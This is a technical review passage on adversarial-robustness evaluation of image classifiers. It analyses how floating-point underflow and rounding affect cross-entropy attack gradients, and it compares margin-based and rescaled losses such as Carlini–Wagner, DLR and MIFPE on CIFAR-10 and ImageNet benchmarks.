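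Yu and colleagues analyse c(1 − p₁) ∇(z₂ − z₁) as a single product, but automatic differentiation computes the weights p₂ and p₁ − 1 separately. The gradient error comes from the mismatch between p₁ − 1, which is inaccurate, and the wrong class's weight p₂, which stays accurate.

The subtraction doesn't justify t* either. The program multiplies by c after computing p₁ − 1, so c scales the weight and its error equally and doesn't affect the relative error. The corrected bound on the relative error is u / (1 − p₁), which with two classes equals u(1 + exp(T)) and increases with T. It is 3.7u at T = 1 and 4.6u at T = 1.28, or 23% larger. Under this bound, t* is slightly worse than T = 1, and smaller values of T are better still. In float32 all of these errors are below 3 × 10⁻⁷, so the ranking has little practical importance.

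### Standard error bounds for softmax

Numerical analysts have studied the softmax without reference to attacks, and their results support a relative error. Blanchard and colleagues proved that, as long as nothing overflows or underflows, each computed probability equals p_i(1 + θ), where |θ| is at most about

(n + 3)u without the shift, and (n + 2 + 2(z₁ − z_n))u with it.

Here n is the number of classes, z_n is the smallest logit, and the shift subtracts the largest logit, as usual. The bound applies to every class separately, however small its probability.

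The largest and smallest of the ten logits above differ by 5.9, which gives a shifted bound of 24u, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ in float32. At t* the scaled difference is 37.6, and the bound rises to 87u, or 5.2 × 10⁻⁶. The scaling therefore makes this bound almost four times larger, while it lowers the published attack bound by 59%. The actual error grows less than the bound, because the difference between the extreme logits mainly affects the least likely classes. Blanchard and colleagues point out that large constants of this kind multiply very small exponentials, which is why the shift does so little harm.

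Their analysis also explains how an accurate softmax routine can produce an inaccurate attack gradient. Let s be the sum of the exponentials for all classes except the leader. They write that for the softmax a program can "safely form 1 + s", since a small s has little influence on the result. This is true for the probabilities. If s is 10⁻⁹, dividing by 1 instead of 1 + s changes each p_i by one part in a billion. But the weight 1 − p₁ equals s/(1 + s), so if s is lost from the sum, the weight becomes 0, a 100% error.

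The error also depends on the formula used to compute the probabilities. Some programs avoid division by computing each probability as exp(z_i − log Σ_j exp(z_j)), and PyTorch's backward pass for log-softmax does the same when it evaluates exp(L_i). Rounding the exponent causes an absolute error that grows with the exponent's size, and the exponential turns this into a relative error in the probability. Blanchard and colleagues compared the formulas on 2,500 sets of logits from a classifier of handwritten digits, using simulated float16 and bfloat16 arithmetic. The version without division was typically less accurate, and its probabilities added up to 1 less closely. The sum matters for an attack because the gradient's weights should add up to exactly zero, and any excess adds a term along the gradient of the true class's logit.

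Some published bounds measure error against the whole vector of probabilities rather than each probability separately. *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (2025), an analysis of the layers of language models, bounds the softmax's rounding error by a multiple of machine epsilon times the norm of the output. For a confident classifier that norm is about 1, so the bound allows an error of about 10⁻⁷ in every probability, including one whose true value is 10⁻⁹. Such a bound would lead to something like a fixed ε_max. The class-by-class bound shows that small probabilities don't have relative errors that large unless the probabilities underflow.

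Softmax error bounds assume that the logits are exact. Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*, examined how input errors spread and found that the softmax is very sensitive to them when its inputs are large. For example, if errors of 0.05% turn two tied logits of 1,000 into 1,000.5 and 999.5, their probabilities change from 0.5 each to 0.73 and 0.27. With logits of 10, the same relative errors would change the probabilities by only 0.0025. Budzinskiy and colleagues also show that the usual shift can make the softmax up to four times as sensitive to such errors.

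Scaling the logits down shrinks the correct difference between them and any error already in them by the same factor, so the relative error stays the same. It can still reduce the error's effect on the probabilities, which depend on the absolute size of the differences. For example, dividing logits of 1,000.5 and 999.5 by 100 gives a difference of 0.01 and probabilities within 0.0025 of one half.

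### Errors from the network's layers

The remaining errors come from the sums of products in the network's layers. If a program adds n numbers x_i one after another, the error of the total is at most

γ_{n−1} Σ|x_i|, where γ_m = m·u / (1 − m·u).

*TAO* (2025), a proposal for verifying neural-network computations, derives this bound by tracking the rounding error of each addition through the later ones. Multiplying every term by c also multiplies the error by c. The condition number of the sum, κ = Σ|x_i| / |Σx_i|, measures how much cancellation magnifies the relative error. When κ is 100, the relative error can be 100 times larger than it would be without cancellation.

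El arar, Filip and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference*, traced these errors from layer to layer. For a network with ReLU units, and leaving out very small terms, their result is

error after a layer ≤ κ · (n·u + error before the layer).

The bound covers the forward pass, which computes the logits. A similar bound should apply to the backward pass, because it also consists of matrix multiplications, and the derivative of a ReLU is 0 or 1.

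The bound grows quickly with depth, because each layer multiplies the errors from all earlier layers. If every sum has 1,000 terms and a condition number of 3, the float32 bound is 0.02% after one layer, 2.2% after five and 530% after ten. The bound therefore doesn't rule out a completely wrong gradient in an ordinary ten-layer network, even when the logit gap is small enough for the softmax to be accurate.

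Real errors should be much smaller, for two reasons. First, the bound assumes that all rounding errors add up in the same direction. Blanchard and colleagues note that if the errors are independent and average zero, the factor n in the bound for a sum becomes a small multiple of √n with high probability. For 1,000 terms, that makes the error about 30 times smaller. Second, the recurrence applies the largest condition number in a layer to every component. In three-layer networks trained on MNIST, El arar and colleagues found that condition numbers varied widely between components, mostly because the totals varied while the sums of absolute values stayed similar. The largest relative errors therefore occur in components close to zero, which matter least to an attack.

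The worst-case bound gives no information for long sums in 16-bit arithmetic, because the denominator of γ is zero or negative once m reaches 2,048 in float16 or 256 in bfloat16. The ten-layer calculation above gives a bound of about 10⁻⁸ in float64, compared with 530% in float32.

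## Which attack losses avoid the problem, and what do they give up?

The Carlini–Wagner and DLR losses avoid underflow by removing the exponentials. A loss called MIFPE keeps them but shrinks the logit gap at every step before computing them. Each of the three lowers the robust accuracy of the "neural level sets" classifier from 79% to between 40% and 45%. All three also weight the wrong classes differently from cross-entropy, and no single weighting works best on every classifier.

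### Dividing the logits by a constant

The simplest remedy is to divide the logits z by a constant s before computing the cross-entropy. The largest softmax weight on a wrong class is then about exp(−Δ/s), so underflow begins at a gap of sλ instead of λ. With s = 10, the float32 underflow threshold rises from 103 to 1,033, and the absorption threshold rises from 16.6 to 166.

Choosing the divisor s is difficult because gaps differ between images and change during the attack. A value that is too small leaves the gradient at zero, and one that is too large weakens the attack, as happened with the adversarially trained binary network.

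*Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (Schwinn, Raab and colleagues, 2021) divides each image's logits by the largest absolute value among them, then multiplies by 10. Every logit then lies between −10 and 10, so any two differ by at most 20 and no weight underflows in float32. But adding a constant to every logit changes the rescaled gaps, even though it leaves the probabilities unchanged. For the logits 4, 2, 1 and −1, the rescaled gap between the two largest is 5. Adding 100 to each logit reduces that gap to 0.19.

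### Margins between logits

The Carlini–Wagner loss is the difference between the largest wrong logit and the true one:

CW = max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y.

The margin loss, max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y, is the largest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit, so it is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. Its gradient is ∇z_k − ∇z_y, where k is the wrong class with the largest logit. The weights on these two logit gradients are +1 and −1 however large the gap between the logits is, so they can't underflow.

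Croce and Hein object that this loss still depends on the scale of the logits, so extreme rescaling could in principle mask the gradient. To defeat a sign-based attack, the rescaling would have to shrink the logits until their own gradients underflowed, for instance by a factor of about 10⁻⁴⁰ in float32. An ℓ2 attack that adds a constant to the gradient's length would fail under less extreme rescaling.

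Their alternative is the difference-of-logits ratio,

DLR = (max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y) / (z₁ − z₃),

where z₁ and z₃ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by a constant, or adding a constant to them, leaves this ratio unchanged. It needs at least three classes.

The denominator also depends on the input, so it contributes to the gradient. While the classifier is right, the gradient is proportional to

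∇z₂ − (1 − r) ∇z₁ − r ∇z₃, with r = (z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃).

When the true class scores far above the rest and the next two scores are close together, r is near 1. The attack then raises the second-highest score but hardly lowers the true class's score. It also lowers the third-highest score, which does not help make the classifier wrong.

Croce and Hein compared the three losses on 43 classifiers under ℓ∞ attack. With Auto-PGD, average robust accuracy was 54.00% for cross-entropy, 49.46% for Carlini–Wagner and 48.53% for DLR. Across all the versions of PGD they tested, the Carlini–Wagner loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single model and never more than 5 points better.

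### Rescaling at every step

Yu and Xu keep the cross-entropy loss but change its input. Their loss, MIFPE (short for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors"), is the cross-entropy of

T · z / Δ, with T = 1.

The program recomputes Δ for each image at each step, so the scaled gap is always 1 and the exponential for the second class is always e⁻¹, about 0.37. This is large enough to avoid both underflow and absorption. The exponentials for classes much further behind can still underflow, but their exact weights would be negligible anyway.

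The program has to treat Δ as a constant when it computes the gradient. With two classes, the scaled gap is 1 for every correctly classified input, so the loss is always log(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.313, and differentiating through Δ would give a gradient of zero.

For the same reason, the loss value is a poor measure of progress. With two classes, it stays at 0.313 until the predicted class changes. Auto-PGD relies on loss values, so MIFPE should work less well with it than with ordinary PGD.

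The weighting also changes during an attack. When the gap is large compared with the distances between the wrong classes, those classes share the weight. Near the decision boundary, the factor 1/Δ becomes large, so nearly all the weight goes to the leading wrong class, as in the Carlini–Wagner loss.

T-MIFPE, the later version by Yu and colleagues, replaces T = 1 with t*, the value that minimises their error bound.

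### One set of logits at two scales

Suppose a classifier has four classes with logits A = 4, B = 2, C = 1 and D = −1, where A is the true class. A second classifier makes the same decisions but has logits 100 times larger, so its gap between A and B is 200, well above the float32 threshold. The table gives the float32 weights on the gradients of the four logits, in the order A, B, C, D. Each set is divided by its weight on B to make the directions comparable.

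| Loss | Logits 4, 2, 1, −1 | Logits 400, 200, 100, −100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −1.42, 1, 0.37, 0.05 | all zero |
| Cross-entropy, logits divided by 100 | −2.96, 1, 0.99, 0.97 | −1.42, 1, 0.37, 0.05 |
| Carlini–Wagner | −1, 1, 0, 0 | −1, 1, 0, 0 |
| DLR | −0.33, 1, −0.67, 0 | −0.33, 1, −0.67, 0 |
| MIFPE | −1.83, 1, 0.61, 0.22 | −1.83, 1, 0.61, 0.22 |
| T-MIFPE (t* = 1.17) | −1.73, 1, 0.56, 0.17 | −1.73, 1, 0.56, 0.17 |

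Dividing by 100 fixes the problem for the second classifier but makes the attack on the first give B, C and D almost equal weight. Dividing by 10 would leave the second classifier with a gap of 20, where absorption removes the weight on A. The last four losses each give the same direction at both scales, but that direction depends on the loss. DLR lowers class C twice as strongly as it lowers the true class, while MIFPE raises C.

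### Scores on CIFAR-10

Yu and Xu ran 100 steps of PGD with each loss, using momentum and a shrinking step size. They compared the results with the lowest robust accuracy listed on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. That accuracy comes from an ensemble of attacks with at least 4,900 steps. The table shows four of their CIFAR-10 models, with accuracies in percent.

| Model | Clean | Cross-entropy | Carlini–Wagner | DLR | MIFPE | AutoAttack reference |
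|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 81.30 | 79.12 | 40.07 | 45.10 | 40.06 | 39.77 |
| Hypersphere embedding | 85.14 | 61.43 | 55.35 | 56.21 | 53.85 | 53.74 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 55.21 | 53.94 | 54.11 | 53.22 | 53.08 |
| Robustness library | 87.03 | 51.56 | 52.07 | 52.81 | 49.84 | 49.25 |

On the neural level sets model, where underflow is well documented, the Carlini–Wagner loss comes within 0.01 points of MIFPE, a difference of one image out of 10,000. An evaluator who only wants to avoid underflow therefore doesn't need to rescale anything. DLR also avoids underflow, but the robust accuracy it measures is five points higher, possibly because it puts so little weight on the true class when the gap is large.

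MIFPE beats the Carlini–Wagner loss on the other three models, by 0.7 to 2.2 points. On the other 18 CIFAR-10 models that Yu and Xu attacked under ℓ∞ budgets, MIFPE left accuracy 2.8 points lower on average than cross-entropy did, and always within 0.6 points of the reference. It was further from the reference on MNIST, where it left one model with 94.88% accuracy, against a reference of 91.40%.

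On the Robustness library model, cross-entropy is stronger than both margin losses, Carlini–Wagner and DLR. The ranking often changes between models. Schwinn and colleagues ran Auto-PGD on 19 CIFAR-10 models and found that, of the three older losses, Carlini–Wagner was strongest on 12, cross-entropy on four and DLR on three. On a model with very large logits, accuracy under attack was 19.12% with cross-entropy and 0.10% or less with either margin loss.

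Schwinn and colleagues' own loss, Jitter, was stronger than all three on every model. It combines their rescaled softmax with a squared-distance error and random noise on the outputs. They tuned the noise strength separately for each model, which the other losses did not need. Jitter's largest lead, 13.8 points, was on a model with unusually small logits.

Two further tables in Yu and Xu's paper need care, because their captions seem to have the models swapped. One caption names TRADES, but the scores match the neural level sets model. They show what happens when MIFPE replaces the original loss in four attacks:

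| Attack | Original loss | MIFPE |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | 79.83 | 49.76 |
| PGD | 79.79 | 40.06 |
| Auto-PGD with DLR | 45.90 | 40.49 |
| AutoAttack | 40.22 | 39.89 |

The other table's caption names neural level sets, but its scores match those for TRADES. This table separates the effect of the loss from the effects of momentum and a shrinking step. Without either setting, accuracy under PGD was 55.46% with cross-entropy and 53.42% with MIFPE, a difference of 2.04 points. Adding both settings lowered accuracy by only 0.25 points with cross-entropy and 0.20 with MIFPE.

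### How many logits should take part?

Yu and Xu argue that margin losses are weaker because they discard most of the logits. They tested this by deliberately causing underflow. They chose the scale factor c so that the logit at a given rank was exactly λ below the largest. This gave that class and all lower-ranked classes zero weight, leaving a fixed number of logits in the gradient. On the TRADES model in float32, PGD became stronger as that number rose from three to ten, but all the scores lay between about 54% and 55.3%.

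The experiment does not isolate the effect of the number of logits, because keeping more of them requires a smaller c, which also reduces rounding error. In the ten-class example from the previous section, keeping three logits gives a scaled gap T of 9.8, and keeping nine gives 3.5. For images with larger gaps, T can exceed 16.6, at which point absorption deletes the true class's term.

The added logits also have almost no influence. With nine logits in that example, the third class has about 4 × 10⁻⁹ times the weight of the second, and the rest have less. Weights this small can change the sign of a gradient component only if the other terms cancel almost exactly, so the change in scale is a more likely cause of the improvement than the extra logits. The main comparison also supports this, because on TRADES the Carlini–Wagner loss, which uses two logits, is stronger than cross-entropy, which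 uses all ten.

A loss that compares the true class only with its closest rival can make an attack fail, even in exact arithmetic. Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, give an example with a linear classifier, two inputs and three classes. The true class leads the second by 0.547 and the third by 0.593, but the third class's logit responds more strongly to the input, so its boundary is 0.50 away, against 0.72 for the second class. The Carlini–Wagner attack moves toward the second class and gets stuck at the edge of the budget. Cross-entropy takes both classes into account and reaches the third. The printed budget of 0.4 is too small to reach either boundary, but the example works as described with a budget of 0.6.

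The opposite failure also occurs, where maximising cross-entropy misses an adversarial example that maximising the margin finds. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) constructs a case with an ℓ2 budget of 0.8. The cross-entropy loss is highest after a move of (0, 0.8), where the classifier is still right, but maximising the margin leads to a move of (0.57, 0.57), which makes the classifier wrong. Rounding plays no part in either failure.

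AutoAttack deals with the problem by running Auto-PGD with a targeted version of DLR against nine wrong classes in turn. Croce and Hein found that this beat the untargeted version on 35 of 36 models outside MNIST, by as much as 12.5 points. On the neural level sets model, it lowered measured robust accuracy from 44.50% to 41.16%. The targeted attack takes nine runs per image, although Croce and Hein also ran the untargeted attack five times.

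### Does T-MIFPE improve on MIFPE?

T-MIFPE is at best a very small improvement over MIFPE. On most of the 15 CIFAR-10 models that Yu and colleagues attacked under ℓ∞ budgets, it lowered robust accuracy by a further 0.03 points or less, which is at most three images out of 10,000. The largest reduction was 0.19 points, and on three models the scores were identical. Yu and colleagues used a single random seed, so differences of a few images could easily come from the random starting points.

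The worked example suggests why the gains are so small. Moving from T = 1 to t* changes the weight on class C from 0.61 to 0.56 and the weight on D from 0.22 to 0.17. The much larger values of t* apply only after an attack has succeeded on an image, so they can't lower the measured robust accuracy if the attack keeps each successful adversarial example it finds.

T-MIFPE was 0.02 and 0.08 points worse than MIFPE on the two ImageNet models. The results also include four exceptions to Yu and colleagues' claim that T-MIFPE improves on GAMA-PGD across all the models. GAMA-PGD is a margin attack with an extra term that at first pushes the classifier's output away from its output on the clean image.

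| Model | GAMA-PGD | MIFPE | T-MIFPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive hardening, CIFAR-100 | 24.97 | 25.24 | 25.16 |
| Overfitting, CIFAR-100 | 19.20 | 19.40 | 19.34 |
| Robustness library, ImageNet | 29.72 | 30.06 | 30.08 |
| Transfer better (ResNet-18), ImageNet | 25.56 | 25.64 | 25.72 |

GAMA-PGD also has serious failures. It left accuracy at 79.69% on the neural level sets model. In the ℓ2 tests it was 4.6 to 8.5 points weaker than plain cross-entropy, possibly because its settings did not suit ℓ2 budgets.

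The theory covers targeted attacks, but Yu and colleagues did not test any. The cap that contains λ is therefore untested on targeted attacks that have not yet succeeded, where it would matter most.

### Switching losses during an attack

An attack can also use two losses in one run, so that each covers the other's weaknesses. Antoniou and colleagues attacked 25 robust models with 100 steps of PGD and switched losses halfway through. Cross-entropy followed by Carlini–Wagner or DLR was stronger than any single loss on all 25 models. Combining Carlini–Wagner with DLR changed the score by at most 0.06 points compared with Carlini–Wagner alone, presumably because the two losses are so similar.

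On TRADES, robust accuracy was 55.47% with cross-entropy alone, 54.21% with Carlini–Wagner alone, and 53.45% when the attack switched between them. The last figure is almost the same as the 53.42% that Yu and Xu measured with MIFPE and plain PGD, although switching losses does not change the scale of the logits.

Al-Najjar and Jelasity's *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, presented at the European neural-network symposium ESANN in April 2026, describes a version for Auto-PGD that uses cross-entropy for the initial phase and DLR for the rest. According to the paper, the initial phase computes a single gradient if the classifier has no random component, so cross-entropy determines only the first step. That step is twice the budget, though, which is enough to move a pixel from one edge of its allowed range to the other.

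They also tested the reverse order and a refined version that adds a few early steps, in which the attack pushes away from the class ranked tenth until the choice of that class stabilises. The table gives robust accuracy in percent for four WRN-28-10 networks, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and 100 attack steps.

| Data | Cross-entropy | DLR | Cross-entropy, then DLR | Refined version | DLR, then cross-entropy | Targeted DLR |
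|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.28 | 68.23 | 67.67 | 67.44 | 69.55 | 67.29 |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.06 | 39.59 | 39.00 | 38.94 | 43.01 | 38.81 |
| SVHN | 68.27 | 66.21 | 65.11 | 64.72 | 67.51 | 64.02 |
| TinyImageNet | 37.43 | 32.52 | 31.44 | 31.40 | 36.45 | 31.28 |

Starting with cross-entropy improved on DLR alone by 0.2 to 1.1 points for all 12 models in the study. The refined version came close to the targeted attack in much less time, taking 275 seconds on the CIFAR-10 network against 1,938 for the targeted attack. It adds little for evaluators who run the targeted attack anyway. Combined with that attack, it lowered the CIFAR-10 score by only 0.02 points more than ordinary DLR did.

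The order of the losses also affects how many steps an attack wastes when gradients underflow. If the cross-entropy gradient underflows, Al-Najjar and Jelasity's attack wastes one step and then continues with DLR, while Antoniou and colleagues' attack would waste half of its steps.

### Margins between probabilities

The broadest recent comparison introduces a loss that brings the exponentials back. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, use the margin between probabilities instead of logits:

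PM = max_{i≠y} p_i − p_y.

The loss p_k − p_y, where y is the true class and k is the leading wrong class, is as exposed to underflow as cross-entropy. Its gradient is p_y times the cross-entropy gradient plus p_k times the gradient of log p_k. When the classifier is very confident in the true class, the cross-entropy gradient and p_k both underflow to zero, so both terms vanish. For the logits 4, 2, 1 and −1, the gradient with respect to the logits is proportional to −1.18, 1, 0.15 and 0.02. For logits 100 times larger, every component is zero in float32.

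Xie and colleagues' tests would not reveal this weakness, because cross-entropy PGD did not collapse on any of the 29 adversarially trained models they took from the top of RobustBench. With ordinary PGD, the probability margin was stronger than cross-entropy, Carlini–Wagner and DLR on all 29. But MIFPE was stronger than the probability margin on 28 of them, usually by about half a point, and came within 0.6 points of AutoAttack on 27.

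The two exceptions were both models listed as "Mixing". On the ImageNet one, robust accuracy was 62.53% under MIFPE, compared with 59.79% under Carlini–Wagner, 59.20% under the probability margin and 58.31% under AutoAttack. MIFPE alone can therefore still overestimate robustness by more than four points, and Xie and colleagues do not explain why it did so here.

Their results also fit the prediction that MIFPE is a poor match for Auto-PGD. On all ten CIFAR-10 models, MIFPE was 0.05 to 1.47 points weaker with Auto-PGD than with ordinary PGD, while cross-entropy was at least as strong with Auto-PGD.

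Xie and colleagues' full attack adds a first stage of 25 steps that uses only one of the two probabilities in the margin. It scored lower than MIFPE with PGD on every model and took about 3% of AutoAttack's running time. The difference from MIFPE with PGD was 0.06 to 0.53 points on all but the ImageNet "Mixing" model. If a classifier has very large logits, an evaluator would still need to rescale them before using this attack.

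## Is rounding error the cause when logits are of ordinary size?

Rounding error is probably not the main cause. Cross-entropy attacks overestimate the robustness of many classifiers whose logit gaps are far too small to cause underflow, and Yu and Xu attribute the overestimate to rounding error. But when they ran their attacks in 16-, 32- and 64-bit arithmetic, robust accuracy was almost the same, even though rounding errors are far smaller at higher precision. Rescaling the logits also changes the direction of the exact gradient, and that change fits the measurements better than rounding error does.

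### The case for rounding

Yu and Xu measured the logit gap Δ on CIFAR-10 images for three published defences. The gaps were below 1 for hypersphere embedding, which normalises a network's features and weights, and below 10 for TRADES, which trains a network to give similar outputs on clean and perturbed images. Most gaps for the neural level sets model were in the thousands, and some reached about 25,000.

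In float32, exp(−Δ) underflows at a gap of about 103, so only the neural level sets model can lose its whole gradient this way. Yet cross-entropy PGD overestimated robustness on all three models. Replacing cross-entropy with MIFPE, the loss that rescales the gap to 1 at every step, lowered measured robustness by 7.6 points on hypersphere embedding, 2.0 on TRADES and 39.1 on neural level sets. In the slides for their paper, Yu and Xu write that "Underflow can not explain all cases" and turn to rounding to explain the rest. This argument by elimination works only if the remaining causes are numerical, and Yu and Xu concede in the paper that floating-point errors are not the only reason attacks fail.

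Their main positive evidence comes from the attacks on TRADES that hold the scaled gap T = cΔ fixed, which they also used to confirm the underflow thresholds. In half precision, these attacks were strongest near T = 1 and weaker at smaller and larger T. The relative-error curve is also lowest there, and the share of zeros in the perturbation followed the same pattern. Yu and Xu call this a strong correlation, but they judged it from the plots and did not calculate a coefficient.

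They also looked at where attacks get stuck, using images on which cross-entropy PGD failed and MIFPE succeeded, again on TRADES but in float32. At each step, they plotted the margin between the true class's logit and the largest other logit. An attack succeeds once this margin falls below zero. Under cross-entropy, the margin fell close to zero within a few steps and then stayed positive, while under MIFPE it passed smoothly through zero. They suggest that rounding errors grow as T approaches zero near the decision boundary and stop the attack just short of success.

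### The same curve in three formats

Yu and Xu repeated the fixed-T attack in float16, float32 and float64. Below the underflow thresholds, the three robust-accuracy curves had the same shape and nearly the same values. Ordinary PGD, which leaves the logits unscaled, also gave almost the same robust accuracy in every format.

Between float16 and float64, the unit roundoff u falls from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁻⁵³, a factor of 2⁴², or about four trillion. If rounding caused the two-point difference between cross-entropy and MIFPE on TRADES, ordinary PGD in float64 should have scored about as low as MIFPE, but it didn't. Yu and Xu conclude that higher precision is not a practical remedy, because it only postpones underflow and takes more computing time. That advice is sound, but the float64 result is also evidence against their explanation that rounding causes the difference.

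A rough calculation suggests that rounding should matter very little in float64. Under the assumptions used for the earlier table of flipped signs, a small relative error r flips a fraction of about r/π of the signs. Suppose rounding throughout the network adds up to a relative error of 10⁻¹² in float64, about 9,000 times the unit roundoff. A 100-step attack on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images computes about three billion gradient components, so the expected number of flipped signs is 0.001, compared with about 10,000 for a float32 error of 10⁻⁵.

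The softmax adds little rounding error on TRADES. At a logit gap of 10, the largest measured, absorption in float32 causes an error of about 0.13% in the true class's weight. That error flips roughly 0.04% of the gradient signs and reduces a step's expected gain by less than 0.0001%.

Ordinary PGD left nearly the same accuracy in float16 as in float32, even though float16 rounding errors are 8,192 times larger. Since errors that large barely changed the result, the much smaller errors in float32 are unlikely to make the attack fail.

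Small errors can still decide whether an attack succeeds on an individual image. One flipped sign early in an attack can slightly change every later step, much as a new random start would. But such changes should help the attack about as often as they hurt it, so they would not consistently overestimate robustness.

Yu and Xu do not specify which parts of the calculation they ran in each format. If they switched only the loss to float64 and left the network in float32, the comparison would rule out rounding in the softmax as the cause, but not rounding in the network's layers. Rescaling the logits is unlikely to fix rounding errors in the layers, though, because multiplying the loss gradient by a constant enlarges the correct gradient and its rounding errors equally.

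Extra precision fails for another reason on the neural level sets model. Its logit gaps are in the thousands, above even float64's underflow threshold of 744. IEEE 754's 128-bit format would underflow at a gap of about 11,400, less than half the model's largest gaps.

### How rescaling changes the exact gradient

As in the tests with divided logits, rescaling changes the direction of the exact gradient when there are at least three classes. After scaling by c, the weights of two wrong classes i and j have the ratio

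p_i / p_j = exp(c(z_i − z_j)).

The larger c is, the more the attack concentrates on the leading wrong class rather than spreading evenly over all the wrong classes. This would happen even with unlimited precision.

As c grows, the attack's direction approaches ∇(z₂ − z₁), the direction of the Carlini–Wagner loss. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) calls this limit a "label-flip" vector, which raises one logit and lowers another. As c approaches zero, every wrong class gets the same weight, and the attack lowers the true class's logit relative to the average of all the logits. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) derives a similar limit for targeted attacks on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. When the attacker divides the logits by a very large number, the cross-entropy gradient becomes nearly proportional to the gradient of the target's logit alone.

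With two classes, there is only one wrong class to weight, so the scaling factor c changes the gradient's length but not its direction. Yu and Xu drew their relative-error curve for two classes but compared it with an attack on ten. With ten classes, rescaling can change the gradient's direction even in exact arithmetic, and the two-class calculation leaves this effect out.

That effect can produce a curve like the one they measured. Suppose a wrong class has a logit as far below the second-largest logit as the second-largest is below the largest. Its weight is exp(−T) times that of the leading wrong class, which is 90% at T = 0.1, 37% at T = 1 and 0.005% at T = 10. As T increases, the attack therefore shifts from targeting nearly all classes at once to targeting a single class. The shift happens around T = 1, where a compromise between the two could well work best. These percentages don't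 depend on the floating-point format, so the curve should look the same in float16, float32 and float64 until absorption or underflow sets in.

The argument does not establish that the best value is exactly 1, and the best value will vary with the model. The zeros in the half-precision perturbations also do not show whether rounding error is the cause. Some may come from gradient components that underflow in float16, but the perturbation is also zero where the attack tries to darken a pixel that is already black.

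### A four-class example without rounding

Suppose that a classifier's input is a single number x, which starts at 0 and may move anywhere between −1 and 1. The true class is A, and the logits are

z_A = 2, z_B = 1.6 + 0.5x, z_C = 1.3 − 0.5x, z_D = 1.2 − 0.5x.

The classifier outputs B once x exceeds 0.8. Decreasing x raises C and D, but neither can overtake A within the budget.

The derivative of the loss with respect to x is 0.5c(p_B − p_C − p_D). Its sign depends on whether p_B exceeds p_C + p_D, which depends on the scale of the logits. At the start the gap is 0.4, so MIFPE multiplies the logits by 1/0.4 = 2.5. The table compares the unscaled attack with MIFPE, using steps of 0.25.

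| | Unscaled, c = 1 | MIFPE, c = 2.5 at the start |
|---|---|---|
| p_B | 0.256 | 0.219 |
| p_C | 0.190 | 0.104 |
| p_D | 0.172 | 0.081 |
| p_B − p_C − p_D | −0.105 | 0.035 |
| Direction of the first step | towards −1 | towards 1 |
| Position after four steps | x = −1 | x = 1 |
| Result | A still leads by 0.2 | classifier outputs B |

The unscaled attack correctly maximizes the cross-entropy loss, raising it from 0.962 to 1.087, the highest value in the allowed range. At x = 1, where the classifier is wrong, the loss is only 0.985. The loss is highest where three wrong classes share the probability and none of them is more probable than A.

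Higher precision would not change the outcome. Even float16 rounding would alter p_B − p_C − p_D by less than 0.01, too little to reverse either sign. About a third of uniformly random starts would help, because they fall above x = 0.34, where the unscaled attack moves towards B.

Concentrating on the leading wrong class is not always better. In Antoniou and colleagues' example from the previous section, the Carlini–Wagner attack focused on the wrong competing class and failed where cross-entropy succeeded. Rescaling should help on average only if the leading wrong class is usually the easiest to reach.

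### Why attacks stall near the boundary

The same mechanism can explain the attacks that stopped just short of success. Suppose an attack has reduced the gap to 0.1, and the logits are 2.0 for the correct class and 1.9, 1.6 and 1.5 for the wrong ones. Unscaled cross-entropy weights the three wrong classes in the proportions 1 : 0.74 : 0.67. MIFPE multiplies the logits by 10, which changes the proportions to 1 : 0.05 : 0.02. The unscaled attack is therefore still raising all three wrong logits, while MIFPE is raising almost only the one closest to overtaking the correct class.

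If the gradients of the four logits are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, the gradients used by the two attacks have opposite signs at about 15% of the pixels. A float32 rounding error of 10⁻⁵ would change the sign at about 0.0003% of the pixels.

Yu and Xu's choice of images also limits what the stalling plot can show. They selected images on which cross-entropy had failed and MIFPE had succeeded, so the final margins had to be positive for one loss and negative for the other. On TRADES, the two scores differ by about 200 images out of 10,000. These are probably images that an attack can only just break within the budget, so a failed attack would likely end close to the boundary whatever the cause. The rapid approach and long stall are still informative, but they don't distinguish rounding from a poor direction.

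Xia, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, found similar failures but explained them without rounding error. They attacked an adversarially trained VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy PGD and recorded how much the loss rose for each image. Some failed attacks raised the loss as much as successful ones. In the ten failed attacks with the largest increases, the network spread its probability over many classes, and no wrong class dominated. Xia and colleagues call these cases gradient traps and attribute them to the choice of loss.

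They illustrate the problem with a classifier that has two inputs and three classes:

z₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂, z₂ = 0.9x₁ + 0.4x₂, z₃ = 0.3x₁ + 0.9x₂.

The subscripts on z number the classes and do not rank the logits, and class 1 is the true class. The attack starts at the point (−0.4, 0.1) with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2. With cross-entropy, it moves to (−0.2, −0.1), which has the highest loss in the allowed range but is still classified correctly. The gap at the starting point is 0.03, so MIFPE multiplies the logits by about 33. Its step goes to (−0.2, 0.3), which the classifier assigns to class 3. Rescaling makes the attack succeed even though no rounding error was involved.

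### Large overestimates at small gaps

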